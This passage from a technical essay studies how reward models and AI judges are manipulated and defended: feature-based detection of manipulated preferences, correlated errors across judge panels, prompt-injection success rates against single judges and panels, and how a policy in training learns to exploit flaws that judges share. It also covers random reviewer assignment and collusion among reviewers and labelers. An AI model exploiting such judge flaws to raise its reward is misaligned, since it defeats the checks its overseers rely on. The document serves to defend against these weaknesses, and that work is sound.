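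The researchers then ran each reward model's internal state through a sparse autoencoder, a small network that re-expresses the state as a much longer list of features, few of which are active at once. Manipulated pairs activated an unusual set of features, which a simple classifier learned to recognize. On a safety dataset, it separated manipulated pairs from ordinary ones with 92% to 98% accuracy. A classifier that used the raw internal state was only 51% to 56% accurate on reworded answers, about the same as guessing.

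Detection was easier than correction. The more successful repair adds a learned adjustment to the reward model's score:

$$r_{\text{corrected}} = r + w \cdot z + b$$

Here $z$ is the list of features (rescaled), and training chooses the weights $w$ and the constant $b$ to restore the right order in manipulated pairs while barely changing ordinary scores. Across four reward models and two datasets, the adjustment restored the right preference in 81% to 100% of pairs with added phrases, but in only 21% to 82% of reworded pairs. For the trigger word, it restored 92% of pairs on one dataset and 21% on the other. A cruder repair, which suppresses the suspicious features, restored about 95% of triggered pairs on both datasets, but when used against rewording, it cut one model's accuracy on a general test from 83% to about 60%.

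These repairs were trained on examples of the manipulation they were meant to undo. Training a policy against the corrected score would push it toward whatever manipulation the correction misses, and the experiments did not include such training. When attacks are rare, most of a detector's alarms are also false. If a detector is right 95% of the time on both manipulated and clean pairs, and one pair in 1,000 is manipulated, only about 2% of its alarms are real. The method might work better as a monitor during training, where a sudden rise in alarms would be stronger evidence of manipulation than any single alarm.

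### How much a panel of judges adds

A developer could average the scores of several AI judges instead of relying on one, but this helps less if the judges make the same mistakes.

Suppose each of $n$ judges makes errors with variance $\sigma^2$, and the errors of any two judges have correlation $r$. The variance of their average error is

$$\frac{\sigma^2}{n}\bigl(1 + (n-1)r\bigr)$$

Independent judges would have a variance of $\sigma^2$ divided by their number. Setting the two equal gives the number of independent judges that the panel is worth:

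$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)r}$$

For eight judges with a correlation of 0.3, this is $8/3.1$, or about 2.6. Adding more judges cannot raise it above $1/r$.

| Judges on the panel | Worth at $r = 0$ | Worth at $r = 0.1$ | Worth at $r = 0.3$ | Worth at $r = 0.6$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 2.5 | 1.9 | 1.4 |
| 8 | 8 | 4.7 | 2.6 | 1.5 |
| 100 | 100 | 9.2 | 3.3 | 1.7 |

Errors that judges share do more damage when a policy is searching for them. If the panel's errors follow a normal distribution, the panel overrates the highest-scoring of many equally good answers by an amount that is, on average, proportional to the standard deviation of its errors. Averaging the scores of eight judges with independent errors would reduce that standard deviation to 35% of a single judge's. If the judges' errors have a correlation of 0.3, eight judges reduce it only to 62%, and a panel of unlimited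 size would still leave 55%.

### Do different models make different mistakes?

Judges' errors can be correlated even when the judges come from different companies. Wei, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Second Opinions or Echoes*, tested up to eight models from different families, including Claude, GPT, Gemini and Kimi, on 1,404 submissions to six machine learning conferences. A single model's scores agreed with those of human reviewers about as well as other humans' did, but all eight models together scored papers only as well as 2.4 to 3.0 human reviewers. The models' scoring errors were two to four times as correlated as those of humans, and even their pooled reviews missed 33% to 47% of the weaknesses that human reviewers had raised.

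The range of 2.4 to 3.0 includes the 2.6 from the formula, but the formula counts independent judges, while the range counts human reviewers, who aren't fully independent either. The result therefore does not show that the correlation between the models was 0.3.

Discussion did not remove the errors the models shared, although their judgments moved closer together after they read each other's reviews. Wei and colleagues tried six remedies, such as using more varied models, pointing out missed weaknesses and discouraging conformity. None both restored the independence of the judgments and improved the panel's scores.

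In a further test, nine models acted as area chair. Newsroom America's *The Cat Anomaly #20* (2026) reports that all nine disagreed with the conference's decision on 11.2% of papers when they read AI reviews, compared with 5.8% when they read the original human reviews. Part of this gap is expected, because the conference had based its decisions on those human reviews.

Human judgment is also an imperfect standard. The main count of missed weaknesses gave the models no credit for problems that only they had noticed. King and Worthington (2026), in *AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best*, conclude that AI reviews are now better than those of well-paid human experts on every measure they could construct. Both results can be true because an excellent reviewer can still miss something, and seven more with the same blind spot will miss it too. *CMU Paper Reviewer*, a comparison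 of human and AI reviews, shows a similar pattern. The AI reviewers raised more significant points than the top-rated human, but their points overlapped much more than humans' do, and three of them together made only about half of the humans' specific criticisms.

Shared errors also occur outside scientific papers. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) compared more than 350 models and found that, on one leaderboard, two models that were both wrong gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Random errors on a question with four options would match a third of the time. Larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when they came from different companies and had different designs. A panel of the best available models may therefore be less varied than the list of company names suggests.

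Some of this agreement may come from the labels. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) took 84 confident errors by a cheaper type of judge and gave the same cases to three language models from different makers. The models repeated the error in 218 of 252 verdicts, when about 121 would have been expected. But the human raters had not been unanimous in 67 of the 84 cases. The criterion may have pointed clearly to one answer, which all the judges chose, while the official label was different. That can't explain the 12 medical cases, where the physicians had all agreed.

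### Panels against a deliberate attack

Panels performed better in Maloyan's tests of prompt injection. The automated search succeeded 74% of the time against Gemma-3-4B alone, 39% against a majority vote of three different models, 27% against five and 19% against seven. With all the filters combined, the success rate was 42%, so three models did about as well as the filters and seven did much better.

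This gain must have come from the attack fooling the committee's other members less often, or on different occasions, because voting alone would not produce it. When judges err independently, a majority is more reliable than a single judge only if each is wrong less than half the time. If an attack fooled each of three such judges 74% of the time, the majority would be wrong 83% of the time. Maloyan reports that committees drawn from one model family reduced the success rate much less. This is a reason to mix families, in addition to the risk that a model favors answers from its own family.

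An attack tuned to one judge often depends on quirks that other judges lack, so a mixed panel can outvote the judge it fools. But training a policy on the panel's combined score gives the highest reward to answers that fool several judges at once, and the correlated errors in the conference study suggest that such answers exist. A panel therefore protects a public leaderboard or a conference, where an attacker gets few attempts, better than it protects a long training run.

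### Mean, median or minimum

How a developer combines the judges' scores determines which of these answers receive a high overall score. The table shows invented scores from a panel of five judges, each rating answers from 0 to 10.

| Answer | Scores | Mean | Median | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 7, 7, 8, 7, 6 | 7 | 7 | 6 |
| Good, but one judge is mistaken or hostile | 7, 7, 8, 7, 1 | 6 | 7 | 1 |
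| Weak, fools one judge | 10, 3, 3, 3, 3 | 4.4 | 3 | 3 |
| Weak, fools three judges | 10, 10, 10, 3, 3 | 7.2 | 10 | 3 |
| Weak, fools all five | 10, 10, 10, 10, 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |

Averaging the judges' scores works well against random errors but is the easiest method to exploit in training. Fooling one judge raises a weak answer's score from 3 to 4.4, so the policy is rewarded for each flaw it finds and can learn to fool the judges one at a time.

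In this example, fooling one or two of the five judges doesn't change the median score, and neither does one hostile judge. But fooling a third raises the policy's score by 7 points all at once. The flaw is therefore harder to find by gradual improvement but gives the policy more reward once found.

If the reward is the lowest score from any judge on the panel, a weak answer has to fool every judge. But any judge can also veto a good answer, so one poisoned or badly calibrated judge can control the whole reward. Training would then favor answers that the harshest judge scores well, which may be cautious and bland. Taking the minimum also requires scores on a common scale, which separately trained reward models lack because Bradley-Terry fitting sets only the gaps between scores.

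Suppose a bad answer has an independent 30% chance of fooling each of five judges. It fools at least one judge 83% of the time, a majority 16% of the time and all five 0.24% of the time. Using the panel's minimum score, so that an answer must fool all five judges, looks far safer than using the maximum score or a majority vote, but a policy that wrote a million such answers would still fool the whole panel about 2,400 times. If the judges also share a flaw that 5% of bad answers exploit, none of the three rules can bring the rate below 5%. Drawing judges at random for each answer would not remove that shared flaw.

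A median seems the best default when the main worry is that someone has compromised one judge. The minimum suits narrow safety checks, where wrongly accepting an answer does much more harm than wrongly rejecting one. Either way, a developer can keep a few judges out of training, as Mahmoud and colleagues did with their three checkers, and stop training when the panel's score keeps rising but the held-out judges' scores do not.

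The outside check should differ from the panel as much as possible, for example by running a program's code or asking a person. It need not cost more than a large panel. At a correlation of 0.3, going from three AI judges to eight only raises the equivalent number of independent judges from 1.9 to 2.6. At Lambert's upper estimate of a cent per AI label, dropping the five extra judges would save five cents per answer, enough to have a person check one answer in 20 at a dollar per check.

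## Assigning judges at random

Conference software normally chooses the assignment of reviewers to papers with the highest total similarity, and the same inputs always give the same result. A reviewer who learns how to look like the best match for a paper can therefore be almost certain of getting it. Random assignment, which large AI conferences already use, removes that certainty. An AI developer could adopt it easily, but how much it would protect a reward model or a policy is less clear.

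### A cap on every reviewer's chances

Jecmen and colleagues proposed that the software should choose probabilities first and draw the actual assignment afterward. Let $S_{rp}$ be the similarity between reviewer $r$ and paper $p$, and $F_{rp}$ the probability that the reviewer gets the paper. The software maximizes the expected total similarity,

$$\sum_{r}\sum_{p} S_{rp}F_{rp}$$

subject to

$$\sum_p F_{rp} \le k, \qquad \sum_r F_{rp} = \ell, \qquad 0 \le F_{rp} \le q$$

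Here $k$ is the most papers a reviewer can take, $\ell$ is the number of reviewers each paper needs, and $q$ is the assignment cap, an upper limit on the probability that a given reviewer gets a given paper. Setting $q$ to 1 gives the ordinary method. Organizers can also set a lower cap for a particular pair, such as a reviewer and a paper whose author they have worked with.

An example with two reviewers and two papers shows the effect of the cap. Each paper needs one reviewer, each reviewer takes one paper, and the similarities are as follows:

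| | Paper A | Paper B |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewer 1 | 0.9 | 0.4 |
| Reviewer 2 | 0.5 | 0.8 |

Only two assignments are possible. Giving A to Reviewer 1 and B to Reviewer 2 yields a total of 1.7, and the swap yields 0.9. If the software picks the better assignment with probability $x$, the expected total is

$$1.7x + 0.9(1-x) = 0.9 + 0.8x$$

Without a cap, $x$ is 1 and the total is 1.7. A cap of 0.5 lowers $x$ to 0.5 and the total to 1.3. The cap can't be any lower, because each paper has only two candidates and their probabilities must add up to 1. In general, a paper assigned $\ell$ reviewers under a cap of $q$ needs at least $\ell/q$ eligible reviewers, so a paper with three reviewers and a cap of 0.5 needs at least six.

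Suppose Reviewer 2 wants Paper A and manipulates her similarities to 1.0 for A and 0.1 for B. The swap would have a total similarity of 1.4, compared with 1.0 for the original assignment, so ordinary software would give her Paper A every time. With the cap, her chance stays at 50%. The cap works the same way against false bids, trimmed profiles and edited abstracts, because it limits the effect of manipulation even when nobody detects it.

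However, the cap applies to each account separately, so at a cap of 0.5, one person with six well-matched accounts could fill all three places on a paper.

### From probabilities to a real assignment

The software still has to turn the probabilities into an assignment, and it cannot do this by tossing a coin for each pair. In the example with a cap of 0.5, four separate tosses would produce a valid assignment only one time in eight. The rest of the time, some paper or reviewer would have too many matches or none.

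The sampling algorithm of Jecmen and colleagues instead adjusts linked probabilities together until every one is 0 or 1. Suppose the cap in the example is 0.7. Reviewer 1 then gets A with probability 0.7 and B with probability 0.3, and Reviewer 2 has the reverse. The algorithm works like this:

1. It finds a closed loop of pairs whose probabilities are still between 0 and 1. Here the loop contains all four pairs.
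2. It calculates how far it can move around the loop, raising one probability and lowering the next, before one of them reaches 0 or 1. Moving by $\alpha = 0.3$ in one direction produces the better assignment. Moving by $\beta = 0.7$ in the other produces the swap.
3. It chooses the first move with probability $\beta/(\alpha+\beta)$, which is 0.7, and the second with probability $\alpha/(\alpha+\beta)$, which is 0.3.
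4. It repeats these steps until no fractional probabilities remain.

The expected change to each probability in a step is zero, since

$$\alpha\cdot\frac{\beta}{\alpha+\beta} - \beta\cdot\frac{\alpha}{\alpha+\beta} = 0$$

Each paper-reviewer pair therefore ends up in the final assignment with exactly the probability it started with. Every step settles at least one value, so the process must end. Because each increase comes with an equal decrease, every paper keeps its full number of reviewers. A reviewer with room for more papers may have a fractional total load, so the algorithm also lets loops pass through these totals, within each reviewer's limits.

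### Why limits on pairs of reviewers are harder

Two colluders on the same paper are much more dangerous than one, so organizers may want to limit the probability that both get it. Limiting each reviewer's individual probability may not be enough, because two reviewers who each have a 50% chance of getting a paper might always get it together or never get it together.

Ideally, organizers could set a separate limit for any two reviewers on any paper. Jecmen and colleagues proved that finding the best assignment under such limits is NP-hard, which means that no known method solves every case in time that grows only polynomially with the size of the problem. Their proof starts from a puzzle already known to be this hard. A hospital has equal numbers of surgeons, nurses and operating rooms, along with a list of acceptable trios, and must work out whether it can staff every room from the list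 using each person once. If the surgeons and nurses become reviewers and the rooms become papers that need two reviewers each, the list becomes a set of limits on pairs. Software that could handle any such limits quickly could therefore solve the puzzle quickly too.

Keeping colleagues apart is easier if each reviewer belongs to only one institution. For every institution $I$ and paper $p$, the organizers add the condition

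$$\sum_{r \in I} F_{rp} \le 1$$

This limits the expected number of reviewers from the institution to one. A modified sampling algorithm then keeps the actual number from exceeding one. For example, if two colleagues each have a 50% chance of getting the paper, the algorithm raises one probability while lowering the other, so exactly one of them gets it. The method works because it controls a single total per institution and paper, without tracking every pair.

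Jecmen and colleagues tested this on data reconstructed from ICLR 2018, with 911 papers and 2,435 reviewers. Keeping members of the same group of 15 apart reduced similarity no further than the cap already had. Even with only three very large groups, the extra loss was 0.9%. But strangers who arrange a deal online don't share an institution. Coauthors don't form separate groups either, since A may have written with B, and B with C, while A and C have never met.

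### What random assignment costs

On the ICLR 2018 data, capping each reviewer's chance of getting any given paper at 50% kept 90.8% of the highest possible similarity. Jecmen and colleagues also simulated a reviewer who bid for one paper and against all others. The reviewer ranked eighth for a paper never got it without bidding, but always got it by bidding this way under ordinary assignment. The reviewer ranked 100th got it more than a quarter of the time. The cap kept everyone's chance to at most 50%, though reviewers with very low similarity were slightly more likely to get the paper than under ordinary assignment, because more people had a chance at each paper. Organizers could probably notice such odd bids by eye.

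Similarity is only a prediction of how good a review will be. *Counterfactual Evaluation of Peer-Review Assignment Policies* (Saveski, Jecmen and colleagues, 2023) studied reviewers' ratings of their own expertise at two events that had used random assignment. One was a 2021 workshop on privacy with 95 papers and a cap of 0.5. The other was AAAI 2022, where one stage matched 8,450 papers with 3,145 senior reviewers at a cap of 0.52.

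The researchers estimated what would have happened without randomness by reweighting the reviews the events received. If a reviewer and submission had a 50% chance of being paired in the real draw, and ordinary assignment would certainly have paired them, that review counted twice. If ordinary assignment would never have paired them, the review was not counted. Some pairs had no chance in the real draw, so the researchers estimated a range for them, assuming for example that a better-matched reviewer would report at least as much expertise.

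Randomness had little effect on reviewers' self-rated expertise. At AAAI, caps of 0.6 or more would have raised average expertise slightly, and at the workshop the difference was negligible for most caps. The 9% loss of similarity on the ICLR data may therefore overstate the loss in review quality. But self-rated expertise is an imperfect measure of quality, because an expert can still write a careless or dishonest review. The benefit of randomness is even harder to measure than the loss in quality, because organizers do not know who was trying to manipulate the assignment.

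The same reweighting lets organizers test other changes without a separate experiment. At the workshop, giving text matching more weight and bids less would have produced more expert reviews. This might also make bid manipulation less effective, though colluders can manipulate text matching too. OpenReview has offered random assignment since 2021, and AAAI used it again in 2023.

### More randomness at the same quality

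A cap limits the highest probability but doesn't control how the software spreads the rest. *A One-Size-Fits-All Approach to Improving Randomness in Paper Assignment* (Xu, Jecmen and colleagues, 2023) illustrates this with a small conference covering two fields. One field has three papers and three reviewers, and the other has two of each. Each paper needs one reviewer, and all reviewers are equally suited to every paper in their own field.

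With a cap of 0.5, the software might give each paper in the larger field two possible reviewers, each with a 50% chance of being assigned. Giving all three reviewers in that field a one-third chance would keep similarity just as high, but the original method treats the two solutions as equally good. Lowering the cap to one third would not help, because papers in the smaller field would then need reviewers from outside it.

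Xu and colleagues replaced each probability $x$ in the goal with a function that rises more slowly as $x$ grows, such as

$$f(x) = x - \beta x^2$$

where $\beta$ now sets how strongly the software favors an even spread. For a paper in the larger field, two reviewers at one half contribute $1 - \beta/2$, while three at one third contribute $1 - \beta/3$. The even spread now scores higher, so the software chooses it.

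On bids from the AAMAS 2015 conference, the new method spread probabilities more evenly at the same similarity, without increasing the highest probability. On the ICLR data, a similar improvement required raising the highest probability by 0.02. NeurIPS used this function with $\beta = 0.1$ in 2024 and 2025, according to *A Unified Framework for Scalable and Robust Paper Assignment* (Cui, Dai and colleagues, 2026).

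Cui and colleagues extended the method to relationships that do not form separate groups. They could not guarantee limits on arbitrary pairs, so they penalized assignments that made past coauthors likely to review the same paper, or made two people who had bid on each other's papers likely to get them. They also changed the sampling step so that, where possible, one coauthor's chance of getting a paper rises as the other's falls. They tested several methods on an artificial conference with 20,000 papers and 22,000 reviewers.

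| Method | Share of highest quality score | Coauthor pairs on the same paper | Reciprocal assignments | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary assignment | 100% | 163 | 86 | 10 minutes |
| Explicit rules, no randomness | 98.5% | 0 | 0 | 4.8 hours |
| Cap only | 99.9% | 172 | 86 | 10 minutes |
| Cap with even spreading | 98.0% | 150 | 117 | 29 minutes |
| Cap, even spreading, penalties and new sampling | 97.4% | 21 | 1 | 18 minutes |

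The cap in these tests was 0.9, which alone would allow a colluder a 90% chance of getting a paper. With a cap this loose, randomness did not reduce reciprocal assignments, but the penalties removed almost all of them. Coauthor pairs fell mainly because of the new sampling step. In a separate comparison with the same penalties, ordinary sampling left 199 of these pairs and the new sampling left 26.

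*CABAL* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that in AAAI's latest review cycle, for AAAI-27, the conference found signs that reviewers had coordinated elsewhere to bid for each other's papers. AAAI responded by restricting such reciprocal assignments and auditing those that remained. In the paper's simulation of a conference with 100 papers and no random assignment, coordinated bids more than doubled colluders' success in getting the papers they wanted.

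But blocking exchanges is a poor substitute for randomness. In a simulation by Xing and Brian, it reduced the success rate of simple pairs from 31% to 26%, and the success rate of the strongest attack only from 67.3% to 66.5%. Colluders can avoid the rule by forming a ring of three. The rule also allows a one-way favor if the partner isn't assigned the other paper.

### Colluders who cannot check on each other

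In the same simulation, random assignment with a cap of 0.35 cut the strongest attack's success rate from 67.3% to 31.1%. That attack combined a ring of colluders, extra bids as camouflage and manipulated text matching. Honest reviewers kept 96.8% of the similarity they would have had under ordinary assignment.

Xing and Brian argue that randomness also makes it harder for colluders to enforce their deals, because missed assignments become common and nobody can see whether a partner really bid. Colluders could respond by dropping a partner who misses the assignment $k$ rounds in a row. This works only if $k is small enough to discourage cheating but large enough to spare honest but unlucky partners.

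A partner who secretly stops bidding receives favors worth $g$ in each of $k$ rounds and avoids the cost $w$ of returning them. Continuing to cooperate is at least as good when

$$\frac{g-w}{1-\delta} \ge g\,\frac{1-\delta^k}{1-\delta}, \quad\text{or}\quad \delta^k \ge \frac{w}{g} = \delta^*$$

where $\delta$ is the weight on the next round and $\delta^*$ the lowest weight at which a deal between strangers can last. Because $\delta$ is below 1, this sets an upper limit on $k$. The lower limit comes from bad luck. If each bid succeeds with probability $\rho$, an honest partner misses $k$ times in a row with probability $(1-\rho)^k$, and Xing and Brian's results correspond to keeping this at or below 10%.

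Under ordinary assignment, $k$ must be between 2.06 and 5.96, so a rule of three, four or five rounds works. Under random assignment, $k$ must be at least 6.19 and at most 5.42, which is impossible, so no rule works. Strangers then can't discourage cheating without often dropping honest partners.

The effect is plausible, but this result depends on narrow margins. After randomization, a five-round rule would wrongly drop an honest partner 16% of the time, and colluders might accept that. If $\delta$ were 0.90 instead of the assumed 0.85, a seven-round rule would meet both conditions. The cap also has to be fairly low. Under the same formulas, with Xing and Brian's other assumptions unchanged, a rule of four or five rounds would still work at the cap of 0.52 that AAAI used in 2022. No rule works once colluders' success rate falls below about 37%. Friends who trust each other may not need a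 rule, and strangers might try to prove their bids by sharing their screens.

Xing and Brian advise conferences to publish the cap. They argue that its effect on enforcement depends on what colluders believe about their chances, so keeping the cap secret would remove that effect. Colluding partners need to be confident that a missed assignment was bad luck and not betrayal.

### Random assignment among hired labelers

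An AI developer whose labelers are equally qualified does not need similarities or an optimization program. It can draw labelers uniformly at random. Suppose 50 of 1,000 labelers are colluding, all do the same amount of work, and the developer draws three for each item. The colluders hold at least two of the three places with probability

$$\frac{\binom{50}{2}\times 950 + \binom{50}{3}}{\binom{1000}{3}} \approx 0.7\%$$

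Without random assignment, they could concentrate their work where it matters most.

| | Colluders choose their items | Developer draws labelers at random |
|---|---|---|
| Items on which colluders hold a majority | Up to 7.5%, of their choice | 0.7%, by chance |
| Colluders' share of all labels | 5% | 5% |
| Colluders' labels on a subject with 200 labels | Up to 200 | About 10 |

The first row matters only if the developer takes a majority vote on each item and trains on the result. Even then, 0.7% understates the coalition's influence, because one colluder can decide the vote when the two honest labelers disagree. If honest labelers independently choose the better answer 73% of the time, two of them will disagree on 39% of items, and a lone colluder will cast the deciding vote on about another 5% of all items. Majority voting therefore works best where honest labelers mostly agree.

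If the developer instead trains the reward model on every individual label, colluders still supply 5% of the training data. Their false labels then contribute about as much to a general bias in the model whether they fall on the same items or different ones.

Random assignment still makes it harder for colluders to pick useful labels to falsify. A coalition that receives a random 5% of the work can't search the whole dataset for the most influential pairs, so its effect should be closer to that of the random flips Wang and colleagues tested than to that of their more effective selected flips.

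Random assignment helps most with rare subjects and triggers. If a subject has 200 labels and reversing a typical preference on it takes 47, a coalition would need almost a quarter of the workforce to receive that many. A malicious labeler who plants a trigger in 212 prompts and also ranks the answers controls all 212 labels. If randomly drawn labelers rank the answers, a coalition making up 5% of the workforce would control only about 11.

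These benefits disappear if labelers can choose their work. Someone who can skip items without limit can wait for the target subject to appear, so the developer should limit skipping or record it. Fake accounts also weaken the protection, because each one gives an attacker another chance of being drawn. When a vendor assigns the work, the developer has to find a way to check the draw or trust the vendor to run it honestly.

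Small groups of specialists are more vulnerable. If three of ten qualified doctors collude and each item gets three randomly drawn judges, the colluders hold a majority on 18% of items. A developer that matches questions to expertise could use the method of Jecmen and colleagues to balance skill against predictability, but the cap doesn't increase the number of honest doctors. Random assignment can't protect ratings that users give to their own conversations unless the developer asks other people to judge the same answers.

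### What a policy learns from randomly drawn judges

Assigning judges at random protects less against a policy in training, because training responds to how well each kind of answer does on average over many attempts.

Suppose the developer draws one AI judge for each answer, choosing judge $j$ with probability $p_j$ whatever the answer says. If that judge would give answer $y$ to prompt $x$ the score $r_j(x,y)$, the expected score is

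$$\bar r(x,y) = \sum_j p_j\, r_j(x,y)$$

The usual training goal then becomes

$$\mathbb{E}[\bar r(x,y)] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$$

with $\beta$ once again the price of drifting from the original policy. This is the same goal as if every judge scored every answer and the developer took the average, weighted by $p_j$. The random draw makes individual updates noisier, but the best policy is the same. Training methods that rescale rewards within each batch make the match approximate instead of exact.

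A random draw therefore hides a flaw only as much as averaging does. The table uses the earlier example, in which one answer in 10,000 is junk, a fooled judge gives it a reward of 1, all other answers get 0, and $\beta$ is 0.1. The developer draws one of five judges with equal probability.

| Judges fooled by the junk | Average reward | Share of junk in the finished policy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 5 | 0.2 | 0.07% |
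| 2 of 5 | 0.4 | 0.5% |
| 3 of 5 | 0.6 | 3.9% |
| 4 of 5 | 0.8 | 23% |
| 5 of 5 | 1.0 | 69% |

Assigning judges at random leaves the policy little to gain from exploiting a flaw in only one of the five, but it doesn't help if all five share the flaw. AI judges often share weaknesses, even across model families, as Wei, Mueller and colleagues found with AI reviewers. Li and colleagues found that reworded abstracts raised scores from both a Gemini and a GPT model, so an author using such an abstract would often have gained whichever model the software picked.

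A more complicated draw has the same problem. If the developer draws three of the five judges and uses their median score, each answer still has a fixed expected reward, and training still pushes the model toward answers with higher ones. Compared with drawing a single judge, the average reward for junk that fools two of the five judges would fall from 0.4 to 0.3, but for junk that fools three it would rise from 0.6 to 0.7.

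Keeping the judge assignments secret does not help, because the policy can learn what earns a high average reward without knowing which judge gave it. But the assignments should not depend on the prompt in a predictable way. If medical questions always go to one judge, the policy can learn that judge's flaws on medical questions and get the full reward for exploiting them.

### Cheaper averages and fairer comparisons

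Drawing one judge at random can still be useful in training, because it trains the policy on the average of five judges' scores, in expectation, with about a fifth of the compute. If someone has compromised one of the five, that judge scores only a fifth of the answers. Random drawing makes the scores noisier, but the developer can reduce the noise by drawing two or three judges per answer.

Random assignment offers more protection when an attacker has only a few attempts, as in a contest or a test before release. If a submission contains text tuned to fool one of five judges, and the organizer draws the judge after receiving it, the attack works 20% of the time. Ten attempts with a new draw each time would raise the chance of at least one success to 89%. The organizer should limit resubmissions or keep the same judge for later versions of an entry, though the submitter may then learn that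 judge's weaknesses.

Random draws also make judges easier to compare. If each judge receives a random sample of the same answers, a large difference between their average scores comes from the judges, not the material. A developer who records the probability of every draw could use the reweighting method of Saveski and colleagues to estimate how a different mix of judges would have scored the answers already collected. That estimate cannot predict which new flaws the policy would learn to exploit if it were trained against the new mix.

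## Keeping judges away from cases in which they have a stake

Random assignment makes it harder for a judge to get a particular item, but some judges can gain from how they score any item they receive. When a conference accepts a fixed share of its submissions, authors who also review are competing with the papers they grade, so giving a rival a low score slightly improves their own chances.

Suppose a reviewer's unfair score pushes a good paper off the accepted list, and its place goes to a paper that had just missed. If 100 papers are equally likely to get the place and one of them is the reviewer's own, the reviewer has a 1 in 100 chance of benefiting. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Reviews Gate Access*, point out that a ring of colluding reviewers multiplies this gain. If five members each have one paper among the 100, every unfair rejection gives the ring a 5 in 100 chance of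 benefiting, while the reviewer's risk of getting caught stays the same.

People respond to this incentive. *On Strategyproof Conference Peer Review* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2018) cites an experiment on peer review of art in which competition led reviewers to grade strategically and made their evaluations less fair.

Conference rules can strengthen reviewers' incentive to mark rivals down. At ICLR 2027, anyone who submits three or more papers must review at least six, and only people with accepted papers at major conferences count as qualified reviewers. Li, Li and colleagues simulated a similar rule. When everyone reviewed honestly, agents who started out qualified had about as many papers accepted per round as the rest (0.285 and 0.282). When reviewers could mark rivals down, the agents who started out qualified had more papers accepted than the rest (0.316 and 0.287). A rule that let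 authors with high past scores submit more papers had a larger effect. Under that rule, reviewers marked rivals down 61% of the time, compared with 10% when everyone had the same limit. The agents' only goal was to get papers accepted, so the percentages do not describe real reviewers.

### Grading only the other groups

The usual remedy is a partition mechanism, which works like this:

1. The organizer divides the participants into groups before anyone grades.
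2. Each participant grades only people in other groups.
3. The organizer fixes the number of places for each group in advance, usually the same for all.
4. Within each group, the places go to the members with the highest scores.

The rule is strategyproof, meaning that no single participant can gain by misreporting. The organizer fixes the number of places in each group, $t$, in advance, and a participant wins a place if her score is among the top $t$ in her group. All the scores in her group come from outsiders, so her own reports change neither her score nor her competitors' scores, and her chance of a place is the same whatever she reports. However, the rule doesn't give anyone a reason to grade carefully.

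Fixing the number of places can shut out good candidates. Suppose eight people in four groups compete for four places, and everyone agrees on how good each person is.

| Group | Members and their quality out of 10 | Winner with one place per group |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ana 9, Ben 8 | Ana |
| 2 | Carla 7, Dev 2 | Carla |
| 3 | Emma 6, Finn 1 | Emma |
| 4 | Gita 4, Hugo 3 | Gita |

Ben is the second-best candidate of the eight, but he loses his place to Gita because he is in the same group as Ana.

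### Letting each group's share vary

Aziz, Lev and colleagues (2019), in *Strategyproof Peer Selection using Randomization, Partitioning, and Apportionment*, reduce this problem by letting the grades decide how many places each group gets. In their rule, Exact Dollar Partition, each participant divides one point among the people they grade, all of whom are in other groups. With $n$ participants and $k$ places, a group whose members receive $P$ points in total earns

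$$s = \frac{kP}{n}$$

places. The rule is still strategyproof. Ben always gives exactly one point to other groups and nothing to his own, so his group's total is the same however he divides the point. He can move places between other groups, but he can't bring one to his own.

Suppose each person in the example splits their point equally among those of the best four (Ana, Ben, Carla and Emma) whom they are allowed to grade. Carla, Dev, Emma and Finn each give two thirds of a point to group 1, and Gita and Hugo each give it half a point. Group 1 therefore receives 11/3 points and earns

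$$\frac{4 \times 11/3}{8} \approx 1.83$$

places. Groups 2 and 3 earn 1.08 each, and group 4 earns none.

A lottery then rounds each share up or down. It always fills four places, and on average each group gets exactly the share it earned. In the example, group 1 gets two places 83% of the time, and when it does, the best four candidates all win. Otherwise, Ana or Ben loses a place to Dev or Finn.

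The rounding has to be random. Participants can move points between other groups, so under a strategyproof rule without a lottery, a group's number of places could depend only on its own share. Among any three groups, the rule would then have to round a share of 1.5 in the same direction for at least two. If both had that share and all other shares were whole numbers, the rule would assign one place too many or too few. The method also needs at least three groups to be useful, because two equal groups would each give all their points to the other and always split the places evenly.

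Aziz and colleagues compared several rules in simulations modeled on a pilot at the National Science Foundation, a US research funder, in which applicants graded each other's proposals. With about 130 proposals, Exact Dollar Partition chose 0.5% to 5% more of the best ones on average than fixed shares did. The advantage reached 25% in the worst cases, where strong proposals were in the same group. With 30 places, it chose about one fewer top proposal than ordinary selection would if everyone graded honestly. It can still choose weak candidates when they share a group with an outstanding one, because the points for that candidate can earn the group places that its weaker members fill.

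The alternatives had worse flaws. The Credible Subset rule is strategyproof but sometimes selects nobody. With 30 places and nine reviews per person, this can happen up to 23% of the time, and asking for more reviews makes it more likely. Another rule draws winners one at a time by lottery, with each candidate's odds set by their points. It is strategyproof only when there is one place. With more, a participant can help a strong rival win the first draw and then face weaker competition in the second.

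### What separation costs a conference

Partitioning is harder at a conference, where papers have several authors and people write several papers. Coauthors share a stake, so they have to be in the same group, along with their other coauthors, and so on. Xu, Zhao and colleagues found that the 489 submissions to ICLR 2017 formed 253 separate blocks of this kind, but the largest contained 371 authors and 133 papers. Many of the people best qualified to review those papers were probably in the same block, so the rule would have barred them from reviewing any of the 133.

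A few prolific authors linked the papers in the large blocks. Removing 50 of them, or 3.5% of all authors, from the reviewer pool cut the largest block to 18 papers. Their own papers could still compete, but they could not mark down rivals.

Xu, Zhao and colleagues then divide the blocks into two groups and have each group review the other's papers. They rank each group's papers separately and merge the two rankings in a pattern fixed beforehand. Merging misplaces some papers, since one group's papers may be better than the other's. If paper quality is unrelated to the grouping and each separate ranking is correct, their formula gives a limit on the error. For 10,000 papers in two equal groups, there is a 95% chance that no paper ends up more than about 1,000 positions from its correct place.

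On data from ICLR 2018, this method reduced the similarity between reviewers and papers by 11%. In *Strategyproofing Peer Assessment via Partitioning*, Dhull, Jecmen and colleagues (2022) tried to choose the groups more carefully and reduced similarity by 11.7%, compared with 16.8% when the blocks were split at random. Removing 53 prolific authors from the reviewer pool lowered the loss to 8.9%. Random assignment with a cap of 50% reduced similarity by about the same amount on the ICLR data, so neither defense clearly preserves similarity better.

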